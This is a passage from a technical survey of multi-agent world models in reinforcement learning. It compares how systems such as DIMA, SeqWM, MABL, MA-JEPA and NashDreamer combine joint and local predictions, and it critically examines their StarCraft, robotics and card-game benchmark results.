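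The test was fairly easy because all the trajectories came from DIMA's final policy, under which one agent's action may reveal a good deal about the other's. Two orders can also have the same average error but give different predictions, since their errors can be in different directions. A test with six agents would be harder, because the model would have to retain information about the first action through five further steps.

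*Gamma-World* (2026), a video model for more than two players, builds the symmetry into the network. It gives the agents identity codes that are equally far apart, like the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron, so no agent has a special position. The model still has to match each action to the right agent. *MultiWorld* (2026) gives the example that when one agent moves left and another moves right, a model without identity markers may confuse which agent moved which way.

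### Two agents who must push together

DIMA's assumption is easiest to check when the outcome depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a heavy box moves only if two agents push it in the same step. In the training data, each agent independently pushes half the time, so the box moves in half of the steps in which a given agent pushes.

Now suppose both agents push. In the first denoising step, an ideal denoiser receives only agent 2's action, so it assigns equal probability to both outcomes. In the next step, it receives agent 1's action and the partly denoised state, which contains the first step's guess but doesn't record that agent 2 pushed. The model therefore predicts only about half the time that the box moves, although it should always predict this. Additional steps don't help, because each one supplies just one of the same two actions.

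If only one agent pushes, the prediction depends on whose action the denoiser takes in last. The idle agent's action, if it comes last, is enough to rule out that the box moved, but if the pushing agent's action comes last, noise left over from the first step can push the prediction closer to "moved". This happens about 5 per cent of the time if the noise level falls from 5 to 0.3 between the two steps.

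DIMA's denoiser can therefore go out of date, just as a per-agent model can. If the agents learn to coordinate, so that agent 2 pushes in 90 per cent of the cases where agent 1 does and vice versa, the predicted chance rises from about 50 to 90 per cent, although the physics has not changed. DIMA's predictions still depend on the agents' policies, even though it predicts the global state and uses every agent's action.

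DIMA nevertheless performed about as well as an ordinary joint model on simulated robots. One likely reason is that each motor command mainly affects its own joint, much as each robot in the earlier example had its own position. If the movements are smooth, recent joint actions may also help the denoiser predict the current ones. Neither factor would help much with a sudden event that requires two simultaneous decisions. DIMA's reward model does receive the full joint action, so it could correctly predict a reward for moving the box even when the predicted state shows the box standing still.

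*COMBO*, a planning system for two to four agents, uses all the actions in every denoising step but evaluates them separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMBO*, run the denoiser once for each agent's action and add up the results, which corresponds to

P(s′ | s, a¹, a²) ∝ P(s′ | s) × [P(s′ | s, a¹)/P(s′ | s)] × [P(s′ | s, a²)/P(s′ | s)]

where ∝ means "proportional to". The box moves in 25 per cent of all cases and in 50 per cent of those where a given agent pushes. The formula gives moving a weight of 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1 and standing still a weight of 0.75 × ⅔ × ⅔ = ⅓, so the predicted chance is 75 per cent. This is better than 50 but still wrong.

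COMBO then continues training on recorded joint actions. In principle, this can correct the prediction in the box example, because the model can learn that an idle agent's contribution outweighs a pushing agent's. It cannot fully correct predictions of an outcome that occurs only when exactly one of two agents acts, because no sum of separate contributions produces that pattern. MultiWorld avoids this restriction by applying attention to the agents' actions, so the effect of one action can depend on the others. A model that receives every action can still use them incorrectly. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) warns that multi-agent models may ignore one player's actions or mix up the effects of several.

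### What grows linearly in DIMA

Besides claiming that DIMA's modelling difficulty is linear in the number of agents, Zhang, Li and colleagues write that its computational complexity is linear in the dimensionality of the state space, "regardless of the number of agents". The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own settings, in which the number of denoising steps rises with the size of the team.

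DIMA uses four denoising steps for two agents and one per agent in larger teams, so a 15-step imagined trajectory takes 60 successive calls to the denoiser for two agents, 90 for six and 1,500 for 100. If each new agent also adds numbers to the global state, every call takes more computation. An ordinary joint diffusion model doesn't need more denoising steps for a larger team, because each step already includes all the actions. DIMA therefore leaves the denoiser less to learn at each step, but it may take more computing time.

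The saving also applies only to predicting the state. The reward model still takes the full joint action as input, so it must handle as many combinations as before.

The largest team in the experiments had six agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues have good reason to be doubtful about teams of hundreds, because a team of 300 would need 4,500 successive calls per trajectory, and the model would have to retain the first agent's contribution through 299 later steps. They propose grouping the agents, which would shorten the chain. If each step took in a whole group's actions, grouping would also help with the box, provided that the two agents who have to push together were in the same group.

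### SeqWM's chain of models

In SeqWM, each agent has its own encoder E, dynamics model D and reward model R, and the agents pass a message e down a line:

- latent state: zⁱₜ = Eⁱ(oⁱₜ)
- next latent state: ẑⁱₜ₊₁ = Dⁱ(zⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, eⁱₜ)
- reward: r̂ⁱₜ = Rⁱ(zⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, eⁱₜ)
- message to the next agent: eⁱ⁺¹ₜ = eⁱₜ ⊕ (zⁱₜ, aⁱₜ)

The symbol ⊕ means that the agent appends its latent state and action to the message it received. The first agent receives an empty message. When the models predict several steps ahead, the messages contain predicted latent states.

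If two robots push the box, the second robot's model receives both actions and can learn that the box moves. The first robot's model receives only its own action, so its prediction depends on what its partner usually does. The chain therefore gives a correct joint prediction only if the later agents' actions don't affect what happens to the earlier ones. The first model can also go out of date like any purely local model, whereas the last has information about the whole team.

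Zhao and colleagues train each agent's model separately to predict its own next latent state, the reward and the expected return. Prediction errors don't flow back through messages to the sender, so agents don't learn what is useful to send. On BottleCap, a task in which two simulated hands open a bottle, simply appending the information nevertheless worked better than using attention or other networks to combine it. Using a recurrent network did worse than no communication at all, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the network's sensitivity to input order.

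During training, Zhao and colleagues shuffle the order of the agents and let each agent skip messages with some probability. Shuffling trains every model in different positions, and the missing messages prepare it for communication failures. The messages get longer along the line, however, since the sixth agent receives information about five others. In a test with six agents, Zhao and colleagues sent only the planned actions, not the latent states.

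### Planning along the chain

Like MAZero's agents when they search ahead, SeqWM's agents use their models to choose each real action. The first agent samples 512 short action sequences, and its policy network suggests another 24. The agent's model simulates each sequence for three steps, and the planner scores it by

r̂ₜ + γr̂ₜ₊₁ + γ²r̂ₜ₊₂ + γ³Q

where Q is the critic's estimate of everything that comes later. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, samples new ones close to them and repeats this for six rounds. The agent then sends its planned actions and predicted trajectory to the next agent, which plans its own actions around them.

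This makes the search much smaller. Each hand in Bi-DexHands has 26 action values, so a three-step plan has 78 numbers for one hand and 156 for both. But the first agent has to commit to a plan before seeing the others' plans. It will start pushing the box only if its model and critic have learned that its partner tends to help.

If each agent had to wait for the one before it to plan, the delay would grow with the number of agents. One plan took 12.8 milliseconds on BottleCap with a powerful graphics card, so five agents planning in turn would take 64 milliseconds. SeqWM avoids the wait by storing the latest messages. All the agents plan at the same time, each using the most recent trajectory it has received, so the time per decision stays roughly constant as the team grows.

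The agents then work with older information. If robot 1 suddenly stops, robot 2 may need one planning cycle to respond and robot 3 another to respond to robot 2's new plan, so a line of five robots can take four cycles to adjust fully. The agents can also use the stored predictions when messages are lost, but a three-step prediction soon runs out if the connection stays down.

Agents also pass on their errors in this way. If the first robot's model overestimates how far the box will move, the second robot will plan for the wrong position. The three-step horizon limits the damage, because each agent soon plans again from a new observation. But an agent can correct only what it observes, and it may not notice an error in a predecessor's intended actions until the robots have moved.

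### Accuracy compared with joint and local models

Zhao and colleagues compared the chain with a joint model and with separate local models on BottleCap. All three had the same number of parameters and trained for 2,500 steps on the same 50,000 environment steps, collected with random actions. On another 1,000 environment steps, the chain and the joint model predicted latent states and rewards with similarly low error, while the local models were much less accurate.

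This comparison isolates the effect of information better than most because the data, loss and model size are the same. However, random actions put the local models at their greatest disadvantage, because one hand's history can't be used to predict the other's next action, whereas trained hands would be more predictable.

The near tie between the chain and the joint model is also surprising. In a chain of two, the first model has no more information than a local model, so it should be just as inaccurate. Separate errors for the first and second hand would show whether lower error on the second offsets higher error on the first. The test also provides little evidence about longer chains, in which a message passes through several models.

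### Tests on real robots

Zhao and colleagues also ran SeqWM on two four-legged Unitree robots in an 8-by-5-metre room. In one task, the robots had to push a box to a target. The box was 1.2 metres wide, weighed about 6 kilograms, and was too large for one robot to steer. One robot provided most of the force while the other made small sideways corrections, as in the simulation.

In the second task, the robots had to pass through a gap 1 metre wide, which was too narrow for both at once. One slowed down to let the other through, and the other then moved aside to make room. In the third task, they herded a smaller robot that moved away from whichever was closer.

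To prepare the models for real conditions, Zhao and colleagues varied the starting positions and friction in simulation and added sensor noise and small delays. They also smoothed the planned actions to protect the motors. The tests show that the chain can work outside a simulator, including on a task that requires joint pushing. But Zhao and colleagues describe individual runs instead of success rates. An eight-camera motion-capture system also supplied the positions of the robots and objects, and robots that rely on their own sensors would have less accurate information to put in their messages.

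### What DIMA and SeqWM need when the agents act

The two systems divide the joint and local parts differently:

| | DIMA | SeqWM |
|---|---|---|
| Joint part | World model, reward model and critic | Messages about earlier agents |
| Local part | Policies | World models, critics and planners |
| Training requires | Recordings of the global state | Each agent's observations, actions and messages |
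| Acting requires | Each agent's policy | Encoders, world models, planners and messages |

DIMA suits a team that can train in a simulator but can't communicate afterwards. Its slow denoising chain doesn't delay the agents when they act, but an agent can't respond to a teammate's plan until it sees the plan's effects.

SeqWM's agents can respond earlier, but they need a working connection and enough computing power to plan at every step. They could skip planning and follow the policy network's suggestions directly, but this lowered the average return by 22 per cent on BottleCap and 39 per cent on a task where one hand passes an object to the other.

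## Joint models for training with local states for acting

SeqWM's agents exchange messages while they act, but agents in many teams can't, so each agent's policy has to work from that agent's information alone. A joint model can still simulate the whole team during training, but a policy trained on the joint model's state may come to depend on information its agent will not have when it acts.

Suppose two agents stand in front of two doors. Only agent 1 can see a light that shows which door is safe, and it always takes that door. The team receives a reward of 10 if agent 2 takes the same door and -10 if it takes the other. Agent 2 can also wait one step, see which door agent 1 takes and follow, which reduces the reward by 1, to 9.

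The joint model's state includes the light, so a policy trained on this state sends agent 2 straight through the safe door and earns 10 in every imagined trajectory. In the real environment, agent 2 has no information about the light, so it picks the safe door half the time and earns 0 on average. A policy trained on agent 2's own information would learn to wait, but the policy trained on the joint state never does, because waiting only reduces its reward in imagination. It fails even though the model's predictions are all correct, because it was trained on information that agent 2 doesn't have when acting.

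An agent with its own state still can't act independently if the model computes that state from every agent's information. MAMBA's agents therefore have to exchange messages at every step. MARIE's policies use predicted observations instead of such states, but usually only the last five. *Decentralized but not compromised* (2025) argues more broadly that most multi-agent model-based methods do not fit centralised training with decentralised execution.

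Four systems let each agent build up a learned memory of its own history while a joint model supplies the imagined experience:

| System | Joint part | Local part | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MABL | Global latent states | Each agent's latent state and memory | The model predicts the local state from the global one |
| DMAWM | Environment module | Agent modules | Training matches the environment module's states to those the agent modules infer |
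| MA-JEPA | Predictor that uses all agents' states and actions | Each agent's encoder, memory and latent state | The agent's own model processes a predicted embedding of its next observation |
| NashDreamer | Model of the whole game | A network that tracks what each player knows | That network processes the player's predicted observation |

### MABL's two levels

MABL gives each agent a global latent state g and a local latent state z. Each has its own memory, k for the global level and h for the local one:

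- global memory: kⁱₜ = f(kⁱₜ₋₁, gⁱₜ₋₁, **a**ₜ₋₁)
- local memory: hⁱₜ = f′(hⁱₜ₋₁, zⁱₜ₋₁, aⁱₜ₋₁)
- from real data: zⁱₜ ~ q(zⁱₜ | hⁱₜ, oⁱₜ), then gⁱₜ ~ q(gⁱₜ | kⁱₜ, zⁱₜ, sₜ)
- in imagination: ĝⁱₜ ~ p(ĝⁱₜ | kⁱₜ), then ẑⁱₜ ~ p(ẑⁱₜ | hⁱₜ, ĝⁱₜ)

With real data, the model infers the local state first, using only the agent's observation and memory. In imagination, it first predicts the global state from everyone's actions, then uses that to predict the local state. The policy receives only the local state and memory, so the agent can act without the global level. The critic also uses the global level.

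Training moves the predicted local state towards the inferred one, which should close the gap. In the door example, agent 2's first observation is the same whatever the light shows, so the local state inferred from it contains no information about the light. A perfectly trained prediction would match that state and contain none either, even though the global state is one of its inputs. An imperfect prediction could still contain some information about the light.

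Venugopal and colleagues describe the local state as more informative because it encodes information derived from the global state. This can be true only in a limited sense, because the global level can influence which parts of an observation the local state keeps, but it can't add facts that can't be inferred from the agent's own history.

MABL's reward predictor uses only the agent's local state and memory, even during training, because Venugopal and colleagues found that this worked better overall. Like any local model, it can therefore go out of date if a teammate's action changes the reward but not the agent's observations.

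### DMAWM's matched states

*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* starts from a related problem, spurious correlations between the agents' latent states. A joint model has to combine the agents' information to predict what happens next, and can mix one agent's information into another's state. If the light ends up in agent 2's imagined state, the two agents' states will match on which door is safe in a way they could not in the real environment.

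In DMAWM, each agent module processes only local information when the agents act, so the modules produce a separate state for each agent. The shared environment module handles the interactions and learns to generate imagined states with the same separate structure. The policies train on these imagined states.

Some correlations between agents are real, and this training should preserve them. For example, if two agents can see the same enemy, their states should agree on whether it is alive. An environment module that samples each agent's state separately could lose this agreement, as MAMBA can.

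### MA-JEPA's predicted embeddings

MA-JEPA links the two parts earlier in the process. An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder computes from an observation. When an agent acts, its model combines the embedding eⁱ of its real observation with its memory hⁱ:

zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ q(zⁱₜ₊₁ | hⁱₜ₊₁, eⁱₜ₊₁)

In imagination, a joint predictor J estimates the embedding from all the agents' states and actions, and the same local network q processes it:

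êⁱₜ₊₁ = Jⁱ(s¹ₜ, …, sⁿₜ, **a**ₜ), then ẑⁱₜ₊₁ ~ q(ẑⁱₜ₊₁ | ĥⁱₜ₊₁, êⁱₜ₊₁)

Here sⁱ is agent i's local state, which consists of its memory and latent state. DMAWM has to make one module's output resemble another's. MA-JEPA uses the same local network in imagination and in the real environment, so only the imagined embedding and history can differ from the real ones.

Kaplowitz and colleagues train the predicted embedding with three losses. Two compare it with embeddings of the real next observation, one from the current encoder and one from a slowly updated copy. The third compares the latent states that the agent's model would infer from the real and predicted embeddings. They also run the model on its own predictions for five steps, using recorded actions, and correct it at steps 2, 4 and 5. This prepares it for imagination, where trajectories are also five steps long.

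This design has trouble with chance events because the joint predictor outputs a single embedding instead of sampling from several possibilities. If an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of dying, the first two losses favour an embedding between "dead" and "alive", which may not correspond to any real observation. The third loss favours embeddings from which the local network samples each outcome about half the time, but its weight is only 0.05. Each agent also samples its own latent state, so two agents can still end up with different outcomes.

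### What an embedding can leave out

Systems such as MAMBA train their latent states by reconstructing every number in the observation, including details that don't affect any decision. An embedding can leave these details out, so the model has less to predict. This should matter most for images, where most pixels are irrelevant. SMAC observations are already compact lists of positions, distances and health values, so there is less to gain.

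Predicting embeddings also creates a risk that reconstruction avoids. If the encoder maps every observation to the same embedding, the prediction is always right but useless. MA-JEPA prevents this with a regulariser called SIGReg, which projects the embeddings onto 256 random directions and encourages the values along each direction to follow a normal distribution. The regulariser keeps the embeddings varied but does not determine which features they describe.

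The encoder could therefore lose details that are important but hard to predict. For example, an enemy's remaining hit points may take up little of the observation but can determine whether an agent should attack or retreat. To counter this, MA-JEPA also predicts rewards, whether the episode continues and which agents are alive, and uses the errors in these predictions to adjust the local states.

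Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that the best encoder recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection if states are normally distributed, the dynamics are linear and the encoder receives the joint observation. These assumptions don't fit StarCraft battles or MA-JEPA's separate local encodings, so the theorem doesn't rule out the loss of important details in SMAC.

MA-JEPA's weakest results came in scenarios that require kiting, in which units repeatedly approach, shoot and retreat. It won 74 per cent of games in 3s_vs_4z, compared with 96 per cent for DMAWM. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that its latent states do not capture these sequences consistently, perhaps because the sequences last longer than the five imagined steps. But DMAWM used only four imagined steps in the same comparison, so a short horizon alone does not explain the gap. MA-JEPA's embeddings may also lose important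 information, since DMAWM, unlike MA-JEPA, reconstructs observations, but the systems differ in many other ways.

### NashDreamer's record of what each player knows

In a game with hidden cards, a leak of joint information would let each player train as if it could see the other's hand. NashDreamer therefore separates the game from the players' knowledge of it. Alongside the joint model, a separate network keeps a record for each player:

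Iⁱₜ = f(Iⁱₜ₋₁, aⁱₜ₋₁, oⁱₜ)

The record stands for the player's information set, the game theory term for a set of histories that the player cannot tell apart. In imagination, the joint model predicts both players' observations, but each player's record includes only that player's observations. The policy uses this record to choose an action. The critic receives both records, but only during training.

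Holeček and Lisý train the records with two losses. The first trains them so that a network can reconstruct the joint model's state from both records together, and the second so that it can reconstruct each player's latest observation and action from that player's record alone. Without the second loss, player 2's record could be useless in a game where player 1 sees everything, because player 1's record could be enough to reconstruct the state.

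This link resembles MA-JEPA's, except that it passes on full observations. In single-agent Dreamer, a poor reconstruction affects only training, but here it becomes part of the simulation. Holeček and Lisý accept this drawback for their compact games and suggest predicting embeddings instead when observations are images.

In the main experiments, NashDreamer received a full summary of what each player knew from the environment, so the network needed little memory. Holeček and Lisý also tested NashDreamer with only the current observation in a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, and found almost no difference. This is evidence that the records can work, but the test covered only one small game without chance events.

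### Results in Goofspiel and Battleship

In the 13-card version of Goofspiel, the players bid cards from their hands for point cards, which appear in random order. The higher bid wins, but the players learn only whether they won, lost or tied. In Battleship, the players place three ships on a 5 × 5 board and try to hit each other's ships.

Holeček and Lisý tested NashDreamer's default policy-learning method, RNaD, and an alternative, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), each with and without the model. They measured NashConv, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to the best response to the other's policy, which is zero at an equilibrium. These games are too large to calculate it exactly, so they trained ten opponents against each policy and used the most successful one for the estimate. The true NashConv could be higher, because a better opponent might exist.

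The table shows the averages after 30,000 training steps, with ranges of two standard deviations across ten training runs. Lower values are better.

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| RNaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| RNaD with NashDreamer | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |
| MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| MMD with NashDreamer | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |

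In Goofspiel, the model more than halved RNaD's distance from equilibrium. The difference between the averages is about 3.7 times its standard error, although the ranges of individual runs overlap. MMD did slightly worse with the model. In Battleship, the model clearly improved MMD but helped RNaD only early in training. After 10,000 steps, RNaD had reached 1.199 with the model and 1.416 without it, but by 30,000 steps the two were about equal.

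Results differed in direct matches, where RNaD with the model won 49.7 per cent of its Goofspiel matches against RNaD without it. In Battleship, it won 66.7 per cent after 10,000 steps and 56.7 per cent after 30,000, even though its distance from equilibrium was no longer better. Holeček and Lisý trust NashConv more because a policy can beat one opponent and still have a weakness that another could exploit. That is reasonable when the aim is an equilibrium, but the gain in Goofspiel did not help against the original RNaD policy.

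Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks, allows NashConv to be calculated exactly. In this game, RNaD with NashDreamer's world model needed only about a quarter as much real experience to match plain RNaD's final result. Counting imagined steps, however, it used roughly ten times as many steps as plain RNaD to reach a similar level. The extra training alone does not explain the improvement, because RNaD with replayed real games did worse even with a comparable total number of steps.

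### Ignored cards in Leduc poker

Leduc poker has six cards, two each of jacks, queens and kings. Each player receives one private card, and a public card follows a round of betting. With its default settings, NashDreamer did worse than plain RNaD because its model failed to learn the private deal. The model often gave several cards a value of 0.3 or more when it should have given one card a value close to 1.

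The problem comes from the two losses that pull the prior and posterior towards each other. Before the deal, the prior can at best give all 30 deals equal probability, whereas the posterior uses the observations and should identify the actual deal. The two therefore differ by ln 30 = 3.40 even in a perfect model. With weights of 1 for the prior's loss and 0.1 for the posterior's, this adds 1.1 × 3.40 = 3.74 to the total loss.

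The model can avoid this penalty by ignoring the cards. Its posterior then equals its prior, but its predictions of observations and rewards become less accurate. In Leduc, the observations consist of zeros and ones, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, so these errors add little to the loss. With the default settings, the measured difference between prior and posterior was about 1.5, roughly enough to distinguish four or five equally likely deals instead of 30.

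Holeček and Lisý prove that this can happen even at the lowest possible loss. In their example, one of 101 equally likely outcomes slightly changes an observation and the final reward. Distinguishing the outcomes adds 1.1 × ln 101 = 5.08 to the loss, while ignoring them adds at most 0.94. They call this posterior collapse. Their proof also applies to the single-agent DreamerV3.

The comparison includes the prior's loss, but only the posterior's loss, which has a weight of 0.1, discourages the encoder from distinguishing the outcomes. Distinguishing them adds 0.1 × ln 101 = 0.46 to the weighted posterior loss and reduces the prediction losses by only about 0.28, so the encoder's loss is still lower if it ignores them.

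Removing the posterior's loss let the model distinguish all the deals in Leduc, but its latent states kept changing faster than the prior could learn to predict them. At chance events, the model gave 63 per cent of its probability to outcomes that the game can't produce, and late in training its policies were the worst of the four variants.

Reducing the two weights to 0.1 and 0.01 improved performance, bringing it close to that of RNaD with replay. The model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players, because it used two independent variables with six values each, and six of the 36 combinations are impossible deals. A variant with a single 34-value variable learned one player's card at the first turn and the other's at the second. This is not how the game works, but it did little harm to the policies.

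Chance events do not always cause this failure. The model helped RNaD in Goofspiel, where the point cards also appear at random. Holeček and Lisý argue that the danger is greatest when an event has many distinct outcomes that matter for strategy. MABL, DMAWM and MA-JEPA also train the prior and posterior towards each other with unequal weights, so they could fail in the same way in similar tasks.

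### Testing the link itself

Venugopal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that joint information helps. They removed MABL's global level, which left a separate DreamerV2 model for each agent, with shared parameters. The win rate fell from 83 to 4 per cent in 3s_vs_4z, from 52 to 5 in Corridor and from 31 to 14 in 3s_vs_5z. MABL also did better outside SMAC. Its average return was 550, compared with 304 without the global level, on a humanoid robot divided between two agents, and 51 compared with 40 in Flatland with five trains. However, they used only three training runs per task, and in Flatland the variation was larger than the difference in average returns.

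Removing the global level in this test cuts the link between the levels, but it also deprives the model of the true state and the other agents' actions, and the critic of its global input. Part of MABL's advantage may therefore come from a better critic. A test that kept the global state for the critic but stopped using it to predict the local state could separate the critic's effect from that of the link.

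A second ablation replaced the agents' separate global states with a single shared one. This also lowered performance in all three scenarios, which Venugopal and colleagues attribute to information irrelevant to some agents. Sharing one state prevents the contradictions that can arise between MABL's separate global states, but consistency was evidently not the main concern in these scenarios. Capacity may have been, since a shared state of the same size holds less information than several separate ones.

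Kaplowitz and colleagues' ablation leaves MA-JEPA's link in place and changes how the joint predictor's errors adjust the local states. One set of errors comes from predicted outcomes, such as rewards, and the other from predicted embeddings. The average win rates over three SMAC scenarios were:

| Errors that adjust the local states | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Outcomes and embeddings | 77.0% |
| Outcomes only | 71.1% |
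| Embeddings only | 69.8% |
| Neither | 73.9% |

Using neither adjustment was better than using only one, and the best combination varied between scenarios. With three training runs per setting, the differences are weak evidence for any of the four combinations. Without either adjustment, the joint predictor still supplied the embeddings, and MA-JEPA kept most of its performance.

A direct test would need no new components. MA-JEPA already trains a local prior that predicts the next latent state from the agent's memory alone, but does not use it in imagination. Training the policies on states from the local prior, with the same joint reward predictor and critic, would measure what the joint embeddings contribute. Training the policies instead on states that the joint predictor generates directly would show whether processing the embeddings through the agent's own model matters.

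NashDreamer's comparisons with RNaD and MMD test the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the players' records. In a single-agent card game, Holeček and Lisý found that NashDreamer's model reproduced the rules exactly, while DreamerV3's included randomness that the game did not have. They credit this partly to the loss that reconstructs the joint state from the records. But they don't let that loss adjust the joint state, so it could not have removed the randomness directly. The other change they mention, training the model to predict legal actions, is a more likely cause.

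## What the benchmark results show

With only 50,000 to 400,000 real steps, world models beat model-free methods on most SMAC maps, often by a wide margin. On simulated robots, some world models do worse than model-free methods. The scores are a poor guide to whether a model should be centralised, because the systems differ in many other ways and the same system can score very differently across papers.

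### StarCraft maps with up to 400,000 steps

Zhang and colleagues tested MARIE on 13 SMAC maps, with four training runs per map. Its median win rate was higher than MAMBA's on 12 of them. The largest difference was on 3s_vs_5z, where MARIE won 88.6 per cent of games after 200,000 real steps and MAMBA won 10.5 per cent. MARIE's average lead was 16 percentage points across all 13 maps, but 11 without 3s_vs_5z.

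The median for 3s_vs_5z also does not show that one of the four runs failed. The median is the average of the middle two runs, here 88.6 per cent. Since no run can exceed 100 per cent, three of the runs must have won at least 77 per cent of their games. The standard deviation was 38.8, which is possible only if the fourth run won less than about 20 per cent. The mean of the four runs would then be between 66 and 74 per cent.

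On MMM, MAMBA won 45 per cent of games and MARIE won 25 per cent, although MAMBA's standard deviation was 27.6. QPLEX, a model-free method, won 88 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents on this map cooperate mainly through short-term behaviour, so long predictions don't help. Later results fit this idea but show that a world model can still do well on the map. DMAWM and MA-JEPA, which predict only four and five steps ahead respectively, both won about 90 per cent of games with the same 100,000 real steps.

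Those later results come from Kaplowitz and colleagues, who ran MA-JEPA, DMAWM and three model-free methods on eight of the 13 maps, with the same real-step budgets as Zhang and colleagues. In the table, the first three columns of scores are Zhang and colleagues' medians over four runs, and the last three are Kaplowitz and colleagues' means over up to three runs. All scores are percentage win rates, with standard deviations in brackets. MAPPO appears twice because both groups tested it.

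| Map | Real steps | MAMBA | MARIE | MAPPO, first test | DMAWM | MA-JEPA | MAPPO, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 99.1 (7.1) | 100.0 (7.1) | 100.0 (0.0) | 95.7 (5.9) | 97.3 (2.5) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 69.1 (12.7) | 81.8 (9.3) | 31.3 (12.9) | 88.0 (7.0) | 78.7 (14.5) | 8.0 (2.6) |
| 8m | 100,000 | 65.0 (7.7) | 89.1 (3.9) | 77.3 (19.5) | 92.0 (4.6) | 92.0 (1.0) | 65.7 (33.1) |
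| MMM | 100,000 | 45.0 (27.6) | 25.0 (3.4) | 4.7 (4.5) | 90.0 (4.6) | 91.0 (3.0) | 20.7 (17.0) |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 93.6 (4.1) | 97.7 (5.9) | 43.8 (15.0) | 99.5 (0.7) | 95.0 (6.1) | 77.0 (7.2) |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 27.7 (12.3) | 63.6 (24.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 95.7 (2.3) | 74.0 (7.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 7.7 (8.7) | 23.6 (14.3) | 3.1 (10.2) | 75.3 (8.9) | 78.3 (9.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |
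| corridor | 400,000 | 21.1 (15.2) | 47.1 (32.2) | 0.0 (0.7) | 50.0 (44.9) | 66.0 (3.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |

*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* reports that DMAWM outperforms earlier model-based and model-free methods. In Kaplowitz and colleagues' tests, DMAWM also outperformed model-free methods, except on 2s_vs_1sc, where MAPPO won every game. DMAWM and MA-JEPA did about equally well overall, with averages of 86 and 84 per cent. MA-JEPA's 16-point lead on corridor is weak evidence because DMAWM's runs there varied so much.

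MA-JEPA and DMAWM both averaged well above MARIE's 66 per cent. Different test conditions probably don't explain most of this gap, because MAPPO's average was almost the same in both tests, at 33 and 34 per cent. However, most of the gap comes from two maps, MMM and 2c_vs_64zg. On the other six maps, MARIE averaged 80 per cent, MA-JEPA 84 and DMAWM 87.

### MATWM with 50,000 steps

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reduces the budget on easy maps to 50,000 steps because several methods win nearly every game with 100,000. It keeps the budget at 200,000 steps on three hard maps. The following scores are again medians over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

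| Map | Real steps | MATWM | MARIE | MAMBA | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 50,000 | 98 (3.2) | 95 (4.4) | 91 (6.2) | 70 (13.0) |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 50,000 | 96 (5.7) | 90 (9.1) | 80 (7.3) | 18 (7.6) |
| 2s3z | 50,000 | 80 (9.0) | 71 (8.6) | 68 (12.1) | 36 (5.8) |
| 3m | 50,000 | 83 (10.4) | 78 (14.1) | 68 (7.7) | 61 (10.2) |
| 3s_vs_3z | 50,000 | 87 (19.4) | 85 (21.8) | 77 (23.7) | 0 (0.0) |
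| 3s_vs_4z | 50,000 | 12 (4.8) | 0 (0.8) | 4 (1.4) | 0 (0.0) |
| 8m | 50,000 | 67 (24.9) | 72 (7.1) | 68 (6.4) | 60 (18.2) |
| MMM | 50,000 | 7 (4.7) | 1 (1.6) | 3 (3.5) | 3 (2.7) |
| so_many_baneling | 50,000 | 86 (22.9) | 73 (12.4) | 66 (14.2) | 52 (8.8) |
| 3s_vs_5z | 200,000 | 64 (26.5) | 66 (28.0) | 6 (10.1) | 0 (0.0) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 7 (7.5) | 14 (8.2) | 0 (0.8) | 0 (0.0) |
| 5m_vs_6m | 200,000 | 46 (21.8) | 40 (11.7) | 14 (7.3) | 0 (0.0) |

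MATWM's average was 61 per cent, compared with 57 for MARIE and 45 for MAMBA. The MATWM paper calls its lead over both "decisive", which is too strong for MARIE. MATWM scored higher than MARIE on nine of the 12 maps, but its lead was larger than both systems' standard deviations only on 3s_vs_4z and MMM, where neither system won many games.

The ranking could also change if the models were trained for a different number of steps. MATWM often takes longer than the other world models to find a winning strategy but then improves faster, so a short test can end before its advantage appears. On 3s_vs_4z, MARIE won no games after 50,000 steps in this test but won 64 per cent after 100,000 steps in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two groups' results for easy maps therefore cannot be combined into one ranking.

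MATWM roughly matched MARIE on StarCraft, even though MATWM predicts each agent without any information from the others and MARIE summarises what the whole team is doing. DMAWM and MA-JEPA, which use joint information during training, also did well, but no published study compares them with MATWM under the same conditions. The StarCraft scores therefore show no consistent advantage for more centralised models.

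### The same baseline in different papers

On the hard maps, Zhang and colleagues and the MATWM paper both used 200,000 real steps and four training runs, so their scores should be close. The results for 3s_vs_5z were:

| Method | In the MARIE paper | In the MATWM paper |
|---|---|---|
| MARIE | 88.6 (38.8) | 66.0 (28.0) |
| MAMBA | 10.5 (14.0) | 6.0 (10.1) |
| MAPPO, QMIX and QPLEX | 0.0 | 0.0 |

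MARIE did far better than MAMBA in both tests, but its lead shrank from 78 points to 60. Chance could explain the smaller lead, because the median of four runs can stay high after one failure but drop sharply after a second poor run. For example, win rates of 10, 85, 92 and 95 per cent have a median of 88.5, but if the 85 were 40, the median would be 66. The special reward loss that Zhang and colleagues used for this map may also have affected the result.

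MAPPO's scores in the eight-map table differ even more. On so_many_baneling, Kaplowitz and colleagues' mean is 33 points above Zhang and colleagues' median, and on 2s3z it is 23 points below. Comparing a mean with a median can't explain most of these gaps, because the standard deviations are too small. Other settings, such as how much data MAPPO collects before each update, may also have differed.

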